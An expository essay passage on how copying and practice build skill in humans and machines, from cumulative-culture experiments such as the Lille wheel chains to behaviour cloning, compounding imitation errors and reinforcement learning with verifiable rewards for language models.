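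There is some evidence against the further possibility that small rewards make participants careless. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, had 226 adults watch an expert choose fishing boats. The participants could choose the expert's last boat, or work out which fish the expert wanted and choose the best available boat for catching it. They seemed to do some of each, and the mixture did not detectably change when the rewards were ten times larger. But the whole bonus was at most $3.50, and the experiment tested how people copied more than how much they copied. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* suggests that fear of taking a risk does not explain low copying either.

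*Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* proposes that people who form their own opinions gain influence because others listen to them, which can make up for being wrong more often. They also supply information that others can use. In Rogers's model, the population does best when people copy less than would be best for each individual, so someone who copies too little for her own good may be helping everyone else. Mesoudi's students could not help anyone in this way, because the people they copied had already finished.

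Finally, as in the hand axe example, people can copy rarely and still get a skill from others. A student who copies an excellent arrowhead on the second hunt and keeps it for the rest of the season has copied on only 1 hunt out of 29.

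## How copying lets a group's skill grow over generations

A student who copies an excellent arrowhead and then improves it leaves a better design for the next person to copy. If this happens often enough, a group can end up with tools and methods that none of its members could have invented alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture, and some also call it the ratchet effect. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* uses the second term for the build-up of beneficial changes over time.

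Cumulative culture works as a loop. Suppose the people of a fishing village carve hooks from shell:

1. Some of them make unusual hooks, by accident, by tinkering or by combining features of two designs.
2. Other people notice which hooks catch the most fish, or who brings home the biggest catch, and choose what or whom to copy.
3. Learners copy those hooks, so the improvement outlives its inventor and the next round of tinkering starts from a better hook.

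Variation introduces changes, copying preserves them, and selection determines which ones spread. A village that copied everything equally would preserve bad changes along with good ones, but if nobody ever made a different hook, there would be nothing to select. *Model 17*, part of an online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, points out that cultural evolution cannot occur unless individual learning adds new variation. Yet researchers have paid much less attention to where variation comes from than to copying and selection, according to *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*.

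### Improving through bad copies

Copying can itself supply variation, because people copy imperfectly. In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, everyone copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. *Model 9* uses fishhook making as its example.

Let $N$ be the number of people, $\alpha$ the amount by which the most common copy falls short, and $\beta$ a measure of how much copies vary. On average, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by

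$$\Delta = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

If $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 1, only about one learner in 150 does better than the person she copied. In a group of 50, the best person's skill falls by about 0.5 per generation. In a group of 200, it rises by about 0.9, because usually at least one learner does better than the person she copied, and everyone in the next generation copies the best learner. The group needs about 83 people for the best person's skill to stay level.

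Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians' tools seem to have become simpler after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Archaeologists dispute this, and the model assumes everyone can find and recognise the most skilled person. But laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups, in partially connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

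### A poisonous root

Henrich makes a broader argument in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks people depend on inherited methods that they could not have worked out alone and often do not understand. One of his main examples is manioc, a starchy root also called cassava. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make them safe in several steps:

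1. They scrape and grate the roots.
2. They wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid.
3. They boil the liquid, which they can then drink.
4. They leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking and eating them.

Suppose a woman wonders whether all these steps are necessary and tries just boiling the roots. The bitter taste goes and nobody is sick that evening, so she concludes that the other steps are unnecessary. But her family may still be eating a little cyanide every day. Over years this can damage the thyroid and the nerves, and she would have little reason to blame a change she made to her cooking long ago. She would have learned by trial and error to drop steps that her family needed.

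Something like this experiment has happened on a large scale. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups have developed effective methods of their own, but these have spread slowly.

Manioc processing is a good case for copying every step, even those that seem to do nothing, as young children often do. How the method arose is less clear. If the women could not see how the extra steps affected their families' health, they could not have chosen them for that reason. Perhaps people copied families who were generally doing well, or some steps spread because they improved the flour.

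Copying without understanding also works badly when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this objection to Henrich. Someone who runs out of the usual materials, or needs an old tool for a new job, often can't adapt the old method without knowing why it worked.

### Faster wheels without better understanding

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes, each holding a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 designs. Students in Lille, in 14 chains of five, each had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

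The wheel is faster when its weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to spin, and when they are high and towards the front, which gives it a better start. After their five attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed of the final wheel rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible speed of about 154. Understanding did not improve, as the first people got an average of 4.6 of the ten predictions right and the fifth got 4.5.

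In another 14 chains, each student also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both principles. Those whose theory covered one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it, and so learned more about that principle but less about the other. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018) also reports that information from others both helped and hindered people trying to work out a general rule.

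The students had some useful intuitions, however. They tended to put the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper front, where it should be for a fast wheel. Derex and colleagues accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement.

### A puzzle box with three stages

In the wheel experiment, people got only designs, speeds and sometimes a written theory from each other, but Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) let learners interact freely. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Sliding a door gave the first reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to the second reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the third.

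| Learners | Time with the box | Reached the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | none |
| Children | 2.5 hours | at least two children in 5 of 8 groups |

Four more chimpanzees and two capuchins reached the second stage. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. Dean and colleagues did not see this combination of behaviour in the other species.

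The result suggests that groups build on earlier solutions more easily when their members help one another. It does not show how much of the children's success came from imitation, because imitation, teaching and sharing occurred together. The children may also have had more experience with buttons and dials. A single child could have discovered all three stages, so the box tested whether solutions spread and build on one another, but not whether a group could invent something no individual could.

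### Choosing whom to copy

Good solutions can be hard to pass on. Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied this by asking 3,450 people to put a row of items into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. People learned from earlier participants over 12 generations in 20 separate populations.

Some sorting methods need fewer comparisons but are harder to grasp. For example, someone who sorts six items by comparing every pair makes 15 comparisons. Someone who builds an ordered row one item at a time, comparing each new item with those in the row from one end until they find its place, makes only about 11 on average. But a person who watches a few of these comparisons may not see the method behind them.

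A few participants discovered exceptionally good but complex methods. These tended to survive in populations where people could choose whom to learn from. Otherwise they often died out, and people ended up with worse methods that were easier to pass on. Copying alone therefore favours methods that are easy to copy, and learners must be able to choose whom they copy if a rare, better method is to survive.

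Selection can also fail when people are reluctant to copy a good solution. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers added an algorithm to chains of people working on a decision problem. The algorithm solved the problem differently from most people and improved performance, but the gain did not last in later generations. People seemed to copy its solutions less often than equally good ones from other people.

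### How much reasoning the improvement requires

François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the wheel experiment in Lyon and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They think cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, not necessarily in words. On this view, someone who inherits a good wheel needs technical reasoning both to see what is good about it and to improve it. They also found that people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better than people who did not, even when they inherited nothing.

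A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains of five (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). All participants passed on a written theory. In some chains the experimenter also asked them to explain their reasoning, and in others they passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. The wheels got faster under all three arrangements.

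The quality of the written theories rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were not related to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test's design was flawed, because people practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

This weakens the claim that understanding did not improve in Lille, but it does not show that better understanding made the wheels faster. People who inherit a faster wheel can write a better theory just by describing where its weights are. Participants also inherited the previous person's theory, so they may have copied some of the improvement in their theories.

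The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Derex and colleagues showed that people can improve a wheel without being able to predict reliably which of two wheels is faster. Osiurak's team has a looser idea of understanding, which would probably include the students' good intuitions about where to put the weights. These intuitions affect which variations people try, and copying saves later students from rediscovering the good ones.

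All three experiments also used an unusually artificial task. Participants set the weights with sliders on a computer while an experimenter adjusted the real wheel. Some participants in Gothenburg did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. People who make bows or canoes handle their materials for years, so they have far more chances to learn how those materials behave.

### Whether technology needs imitation

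Participants in the Lille and Gothenburg experiments inherited designs, speeds and, in many chains, a written theory. Nobody watched an earlier participant at work, so imitation in the narrow sense played no part.

Heyes thinks this is typical of technology. She describes experiments in which chains of groups built towers out of raw spaghetti. The towers improved just as much when each group saw only the previous group's finished tower as when it watched that group at work. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that young children can also copy a design without seeing how anyone made it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes a basket-making experiment in which teaching was useful but not essential. It suggests that people can often work out how to make a simple object from the finished product, but that this is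 much less plausible when the construction is hard to see.

Heyes also thinks imitation may have helped technology indirectly, through gestures and rituals, where she considers it most important. Shared rituals make groups more cooperative, and cooperative groups can sustain long periods of teaching and a division of labour.

Part of this dispute is about words. Heyes says that when Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in the 1980s that culture depends on imitation, they meant only that it depends on social learning. But some researchers do think that technology benefits from copying movements. According to *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, a learner who copies both the movement and the result can use one to correct mistakes about the other. This could help when it's hard to tell from a finished object how it was made. The spaghetti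 towers don't test this, because it's easy to see how to stick spaghetti together.

Cumulative culture seems to need more than stimulus enhancement. Van der Post, Franz and Laland (2017), in *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, simulated foragers that learned skills in different ways. Stimulus enhancement, in which foragers were simply drawn to places where others were feeding, could produce different traditions in different groups, but skills accumulated only when the foragers learned by observing. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* reports that most wild great tits could not learn a two-step puzzle from scratch. They learned the separate steps from other birds and then combined them on their own.

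### How traditions survive inaccurate copying

If people copy inaccurately, it is surprising that complicated skills last for generations. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* considers learners who copy each part of a practice separately and get about 15 per cent of the parts wrong. At that rate, a learner would copy a 10-part practice without error about once in five attempts, and a 40-part practice about once in 670.

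One explanation for how a group's skill grows over generations is that humans copy unusually accurately. Another is that learners reconstruct a skill from what they see, what they already know and what the task requires. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* describes these as the two sides of a continuing debate. Olivier Morin takes the second view in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, arguing that a general ability to imitate faithfully is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions to emerge.

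Learners can do much of the reconstructing by trial and error, as the fledgling sparrows did when they arrived at their mother's method by adjusting their own actions. In *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, Truskanov and Prat (2018) modeled exact copying and copying that includes some trial and error. Traditions that depended on exact copying were fragile even in a slightly noisy world. When learners also used trial and error, traditions formed more easily and were less likely to collapse after a rare change in the environment.

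A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose people crack a nut by hitting it at a particular angle, and each learner misjudges the demonstrator's angle by about 2 degrees in either direction.

1. Exact copiers use the angle they think they saw, and the next generation copies that angle with new errors. The errors add up, so after 25 generations people are typically about 10 degrees out.
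2. Other learners start from the same rough copy but then practise on nuts. Suppose practice removes half of whatever error they have when they start. Their typical error then settles at about 1.2 degrees, however many generations pass.
3. Now suppose a new kind of nut needs an angle 10 degrees steeper. The exact copiers have no way to correct for this. Those who practise are still about 5 degrees out after one generation, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three.

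If $e_t$ is the error in generation $t$ and $n_t$ is the new copying mistake, the two kinds of learner follow

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + n_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_t + n_t)$$

The learners who practise end up closer to their ancestors' method than those who don't, although they copy no more accurately. Every generation practises on the same kind of nuts, so practice corrects everyone's mistakes in the same direction. An observer who saw only the finished skill could easily attribute its stability to precise imitation.

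Practice can correct inexact copying only if it gives quick and accurate feedback. A learner knows immediately whether a nut has cracked, but someone who adjusts her manioc recipe by taste will move away from the safe method. So exact copying is most valuable for skills whose benefits are slow to appear, which is where Henrich finds his best examples. For many ordinary tools, Truskanov and Prat's explanation seems more plausible.

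People also seem to adjust what they pass on to suit how variable their environment is. In an experiment by Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), reported in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, each generation left information for the next. People in a stable environment more often told their successors what to do, while those in a variable one tended to explain which outcomes were valuable and what caused them, so that their successors could work out the procedure themselves.

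### What a single learner gains

The first and fifth people in the Lille chains had the same number of attempts, but the fifth finished with wheels that were about 18 per cent faster. The fifth people were no better than the first at predicting which wheels would be faster. They did better because they could start from the previous person's fourth and fifth attempts, which included improvements from earlier in the chain.

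Chains like these do not prove that the group achieved something no individual could. The fifth wheel builder benefited from up to 25 attempts in all, and one person with 25 attempts might have done as well. Helena Miton and Mathieu Charbonneau (2018) similarly criticize laboratory studies of cumulative culture, whose tasks are often simple enough for people to solve alone. The case for group achievement is stronger for skills that took many lifetimes of attempts to develop, because no individual could make that many.

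Copying gives a learner a better starting point, but an exact copy of the previous person's wheel would have been no faster. For the wheels to keep improving, somebody had to move a weight to a new position and time the wheel again.

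## How machines are trained to copy, and where copying alone falls short

The students in Lille started from someone else's wheel and then tested changes to it. A machine that learns only by imitation also gets a good start, but it never tests changes, so it doesn't learn how its own actions turn out.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An engineer who has recorded a human driver could use it to make a car drive itself:

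1. She splits the recording into pairs, each made up of a situation (what the cameras showed) and the action the driver took.
2. For each situation, the system gives every possible action a probability, such as 70 per cent for going straight on, 20 per cent for steering left and 10 per cent for steering right.
3. She adjusts the system so that it gives a higher probability to what the driver really did.

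To decide how much to adjust it, she uses a measure of error called the loss. If the driver took action $a$ in situation $s$, and the system gave that action the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the driver steered left, a system that assigned that action a probability of 20 per cent has a loss of about 1.6. At 90 per cent, the loss would be about 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

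Engineers pretrain language models the same way. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to what the writer wrote next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

Imitation was common in machine learning before large language models. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called it "a dominant training paradigm", although few people thought of it that way. His examples were systems that copy the people who label photographs, translate texts or transcribe speech. He named reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions.

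A system that labels photographs has an easier job than one that drives a car, because a labeling mistake doesn't affect which photograph comes next. When a driving system steers slightly too far to the right, its next view of the road is from that position.

### How small errors add up

The human driver stayed in her lane, so her recording contains few examples of how to get back into it. A system that has drifted towards the verge therefore has little to copy. It is more likely to make another mistake, and may drift further.

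Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and in situations the demonstrator met, the copier chooses a different action at a rate of $e$ per step. That makes $eT$ mistakes in an average run. At worst, a single mistake ruins every step of the task. If a ruined step costs 1, the extra cost can be as high as

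$$eT \times T = eT^2$$

If the copier could instead recover from each mistake at once, it would lose only $eT$ steps on average. With a 1 per cent error rate ($e = 0.01$) and 100 steps, that is 1 step, compared with up to 100 without immediate recovery.

The upper limit assumes that the mistakes come right at the start. If they are equally likely at every step, and the copier never recovers from the first one, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average:

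| Steps in the task | Lost if it recovers at once | Lost if it never recovers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 200 |

(For 200 steps, $eT^2$ is 400, but the copier cannot lose more steps than the task has.)

One remedy is for the demonstrator to show the copier how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The engineer lets the half-trained system drive and asks the human driver what she would have done in each situation it got into. The engineer then adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the system and repeats the process. A tutor helps a beginner at stone toolmaking in a similar way, by explaining what was wrong with the last blow.

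With this method, the extra cost is at most $ueT$, where $e$ is now the error rate in the situations the copier itself gets into, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. If she can steer back into the lane after losing one step, $u$ is 1, and the copier in the example loses at most 1 step in 100. But if one wrong turn puts the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than it would be without her answers.

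### When the limit is too pessimistic

Behaviour cloning often works better than the $eT^2$ limit suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) partly explains this by analysing whole runs instead of single steps.

If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the copier faces the same situations as she does until it first disagrees with her. The chance that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. If they disagree at some point in 5 per cent of runs, the copier loses, on average, at most 5 per cent of the largest possible payoff, however badly it does after a mistake.

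Foster and colleagues then show how fast this chance falls as the number of demonstrations, $n$, increases. If $R$ is the largest payoff a run can have, the copier's shortfall is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the copier could learn, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the task. If every step can earn 1, then $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Ross and Bagnell's formula takes the error rate per step as given, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from.

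The result assumes that the copier can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses much the same rule throughout the task. If it needs a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth can return. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no method, even one that can question the demonstrator, can avoid this growth in the worst case without further assumptions. The number of demonstrations needed can also grow with $T^2$ if the demonstrator sometimes acts at random.

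Foster and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. In both, copiers fell no further behind the demonstrator on longer runs. But they fell further behind in a task where they had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. In all these tests, the demonstrator was a neural network and the copier had the same structure, so it could in principle match the demonstrator exactly.

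A language model may not be able to match the people who wrote its training text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when a model cannot represent its source exactly, errors can grow with the length of the text, and that changing how the model scores each word cannot fully solve this.

Robots have a further problem, because a robot's arm always ends up at a slightly different angle from the one it is copying, whereas a language model can choose the exact word a writer would have chosen. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors in movement can grow exponentially. For example, a 1-millimetre error that grew by 10 per cent at each step would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

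This can happen even with a machine that would settle down if left alone. Two machines may behave almost identically in the demonstrations yet need different corrections. A copier that cannot tell which one it is controlling may make the errors worse by trying to correct them. In one of the simulations, random movements eventually did better than any of the trained copiers.

Engineers can reduce the problem by having the robot choose several movements at once and carry them all out before looking again, which they call action chunking. They can also collect more varied demonstrations, so that the robot sees how to correct small errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both methods.

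### Reasons missing from the demonstrations

A copier can also fail because it lacks information that the demonstrator acted on. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to other cars' horns but is recorded without sound. In one version, the driver always gets a payoff of 1, but the copier averages 0.5 whatever policy it learns and however much silent video it trains on.

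Imitation can sometimes succeed even when the copier and the demonstrator sense different things. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether it can. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proposes that the copier may also be able to infer what it cannot sense from what happened earlier. For example, a car that cannot detect ice might infer it from how the car slid at the last bend.

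But giving the copier more information can make it perform worse. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts a few seconds, so in the recording the light is a strong sign that the driver will keep braking. A system that learns to brake when the light is on will do well on the recording, but on the road it may never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found mistakes about causes in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving, and corrected them by letting the copier try things out or question the expert.

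Text also leaves out reasons. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts that led the mathematician to it. *Reason to Play* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of how much this can matter. Eight language models played unfamiliar video games and could read a record of their earlier moves. When the record left out the reasoning behind the moves, the models solved only 13 to 31 per cent of the levels, and none solved more than half the levels of any game. When the reasoning was included, several solved more than 80 per cent of the levels in two of the games. The experiment changed what the models could read while playing, not what they had learned in training, so it does not directly measure what imitation learning loses.

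### How a copier can beat everyone it copies

A copier can also do better than all its demonstrators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this transcendence and attributes it to a copier's ability to combine what different people know.

Suppose five chess players each understand a different fifth of all positions. In those positions they always find the best move, and elsewhere they guess among four moves, one of which is the best. Each player is right 40 per cent of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other four spread their guesses evenly, so the best move gets 40 per cent of the choices and each of the other three gets 20 per cent.

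Suppose players choose the right move 40 per cent of the time and split their mistakes among other moves, each of them less common. A system that reproduces these percentages will also be right 40 per cent of the time. But if it always plays the most common move, it will always be right.

Engineers can move a system towards the commonest choice by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. If the system originally gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, it now plays that move with probability

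$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

This works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move, as before, but the other 60 per cent all fall into the same trap. Lowering the temperature then makes the system worse:

| Temperature | Best move, scattered mistakes | Best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the percentages) | 40% | 40% |
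| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Always play the commonest move | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models on the moves and results of online chess games, without giving them the board positions or the rules. One model learned from players rated no higher than 1,000, and another from players rated up to 1,300. At a very low temperature, both reached a rating of about 1,500.

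The lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions, which fits the idea that it removes occasional blunders. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

A third model learned from players rated up to 1,500 and did no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes mostly explain the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. The moves in the third model's data were also less varied, so there was less disagreement to cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three models.

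Removing mistakes is only one way to beat the demonstrators. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two others: relying on whichever expert knows the subject, and generalising to problems that none of the experts could solve. They studied all three with simulated experts who knew different facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped. The chess results show only the removal of mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say these results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

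### How far demonstrations carry robots

Imitation can teach a robot a short task quite well if the demonstrations are good. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* repeats some standard tests of this. In one, a simulated robot has to fit a square nut over a peg:

| Demonstrations | Who gave them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | skilled operator | 33% |
| 90 | skilled operator | 70% |
| 180 | skilled operator | 88% |
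| 90 | better operators in a mixed group | 61% |
| 90 | worse operators in a mixed group | 42% |

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) reports the best result each system reached during training, so these figures somewhat overstate performance. They still suggest that the skill of the demonstrators matters about as much as the number of demonstrations.

Experience of other tasks helps too. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, compared robots in blind, randomised trials. It found that robots that had first learned from demonstrations of many tasks were more reliable and needed far fewer demonstrations to learn a new one.

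Longer tasks are much harder. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest for simulated household robots, with tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry. Teams had 10,000 demonstrations to learn from. The system in *Openpi Comet* (2025) completed 22 of the tasks and scored 0.25 out of 1, with partial credit for unfinished ones.

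*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 contest, which had 100 tasks and about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, and gave robots less time to finish. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a single model fully completed 27 per cent of its attempts, while a larger system built around several models completed 45 per cent and scored 0.64 with partial credit. These results come from the team's own tests on the public version of the tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with those of 2025. They also measure whole systems, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from better imitation.

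Long tasks are hard partly because the robot has to get every step right. A robot that succeeds at each of 20 steps 96 per cent of the time will complete the whole task only 44 per cent of the time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), from that year's runner-up, also points out that similar views can call for different actions at different stages. A robot in front of a closed cupboard may need to open it, or may have just finished putting the plates away.

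Practice can make up for some of what demonstrations leave out. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot that first learned by imitation to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Human corrections and reinforcement learning then roughly halved its failures, and more than doubled its speed on some of the harder tasks. But reinforcement learning doesn't always beat imitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, mentions tasks that robots learned from human demonstrations but could not learn with the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison.

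### Game players and language models

Video games offer far more demonstrations than robots do, because so many people post recordings of themselves playing. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, the resulting system succeeded up to 52 per cent more often than systems trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 25 to 38 per cent.

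*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system trained on records of play and a large amount of other data. It reports that the system played unfamiliar 3D web games nearly as well as people new to them. These results suggest that what a system copies in one game can help it in another.

More data does not always improve results. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a small network learned to play a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. It learned to follow the ball, but after a collision its peg tended to drift to the wall, where the human players rarely went. With about 60 times as much computer-generated data, the network hit the ball more often and moved more like its demonstrator, but its results did not measurably improve. A larger network might have made better use of the data.

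It is hard to tell how far imitation alone can take language models, because developers usually also train their strongest models with reinforcement learning. The chess models are a clearer case because they learned only by predicting the next character in a game record. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played much better than those players, but slightly worse than Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its easiest setting. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept stronger players' games out of the data, so this is not the best that imitation can do in chess.

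## Practice after copying in AI training

Unlike the chess models, the strongest language models learn by practice as well as by copying. After pretraining, and usually some supervised fine-tuning, they work on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions and programming tasks. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### How a model practises

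One round of practice usually goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight. It chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
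4. It then makes the words in the above-average attempts more likely and the words in the below-average ones less likely.

In a common method called GRPO, an attempt that scores $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average. Every weight is then zero (in practice, a tiny number added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is most likely to happen with the hardest problems, which are the ones that could teach the model most.

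A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 57 per cent of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this falls to 8 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An untrained network, which produces random pieces of words, would practically never write a correct proof. Developers therefore choose problems to suit the model. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models that many keep only problems the model solves roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

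Copying gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, says that imitation is useful to "bootstrap to nonzero pass rate", but that a model must then learn from its own attempts to beat its teacher. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested models on 100 tasks that involved fixing faults in real software. A model trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations scored 1.0 per cent, one trained only on a small set of demonstrations scored 23.7 per cent, and one trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning scored 35.7 per cent. Even the first model had been pretrained, but pretraining alone gave it too few successes to build on.

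A model can learn from failure alone if the training method makes wrong attempts less likely even when there is no right one to compare them with. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used such a method only on problems that a model had just failed eight times out of eight. Afterwards, the model could solve more problems within 256 attempts on two test sets. But it had already been pretrained for mathematics, so its other attempts were often sensible. A random network that learns to avoid one meaningless string is still likely to produce another.

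Another remedy is to give the model a few more examples to copy. Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability and had a stronger model write out solutions to 20 of them. The weaker model copied these and then went back to practising. After three rounds, the share of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by 0.5 points. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so the copied solutions may not explain the whole gain.

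### Starting without human examples

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The team had first trained a network to copy strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, until it could predict their next move 57 per cent of the time. After then playing against earlier versions of itself, the network won more than 80 per cent of games against the version that had only copied.

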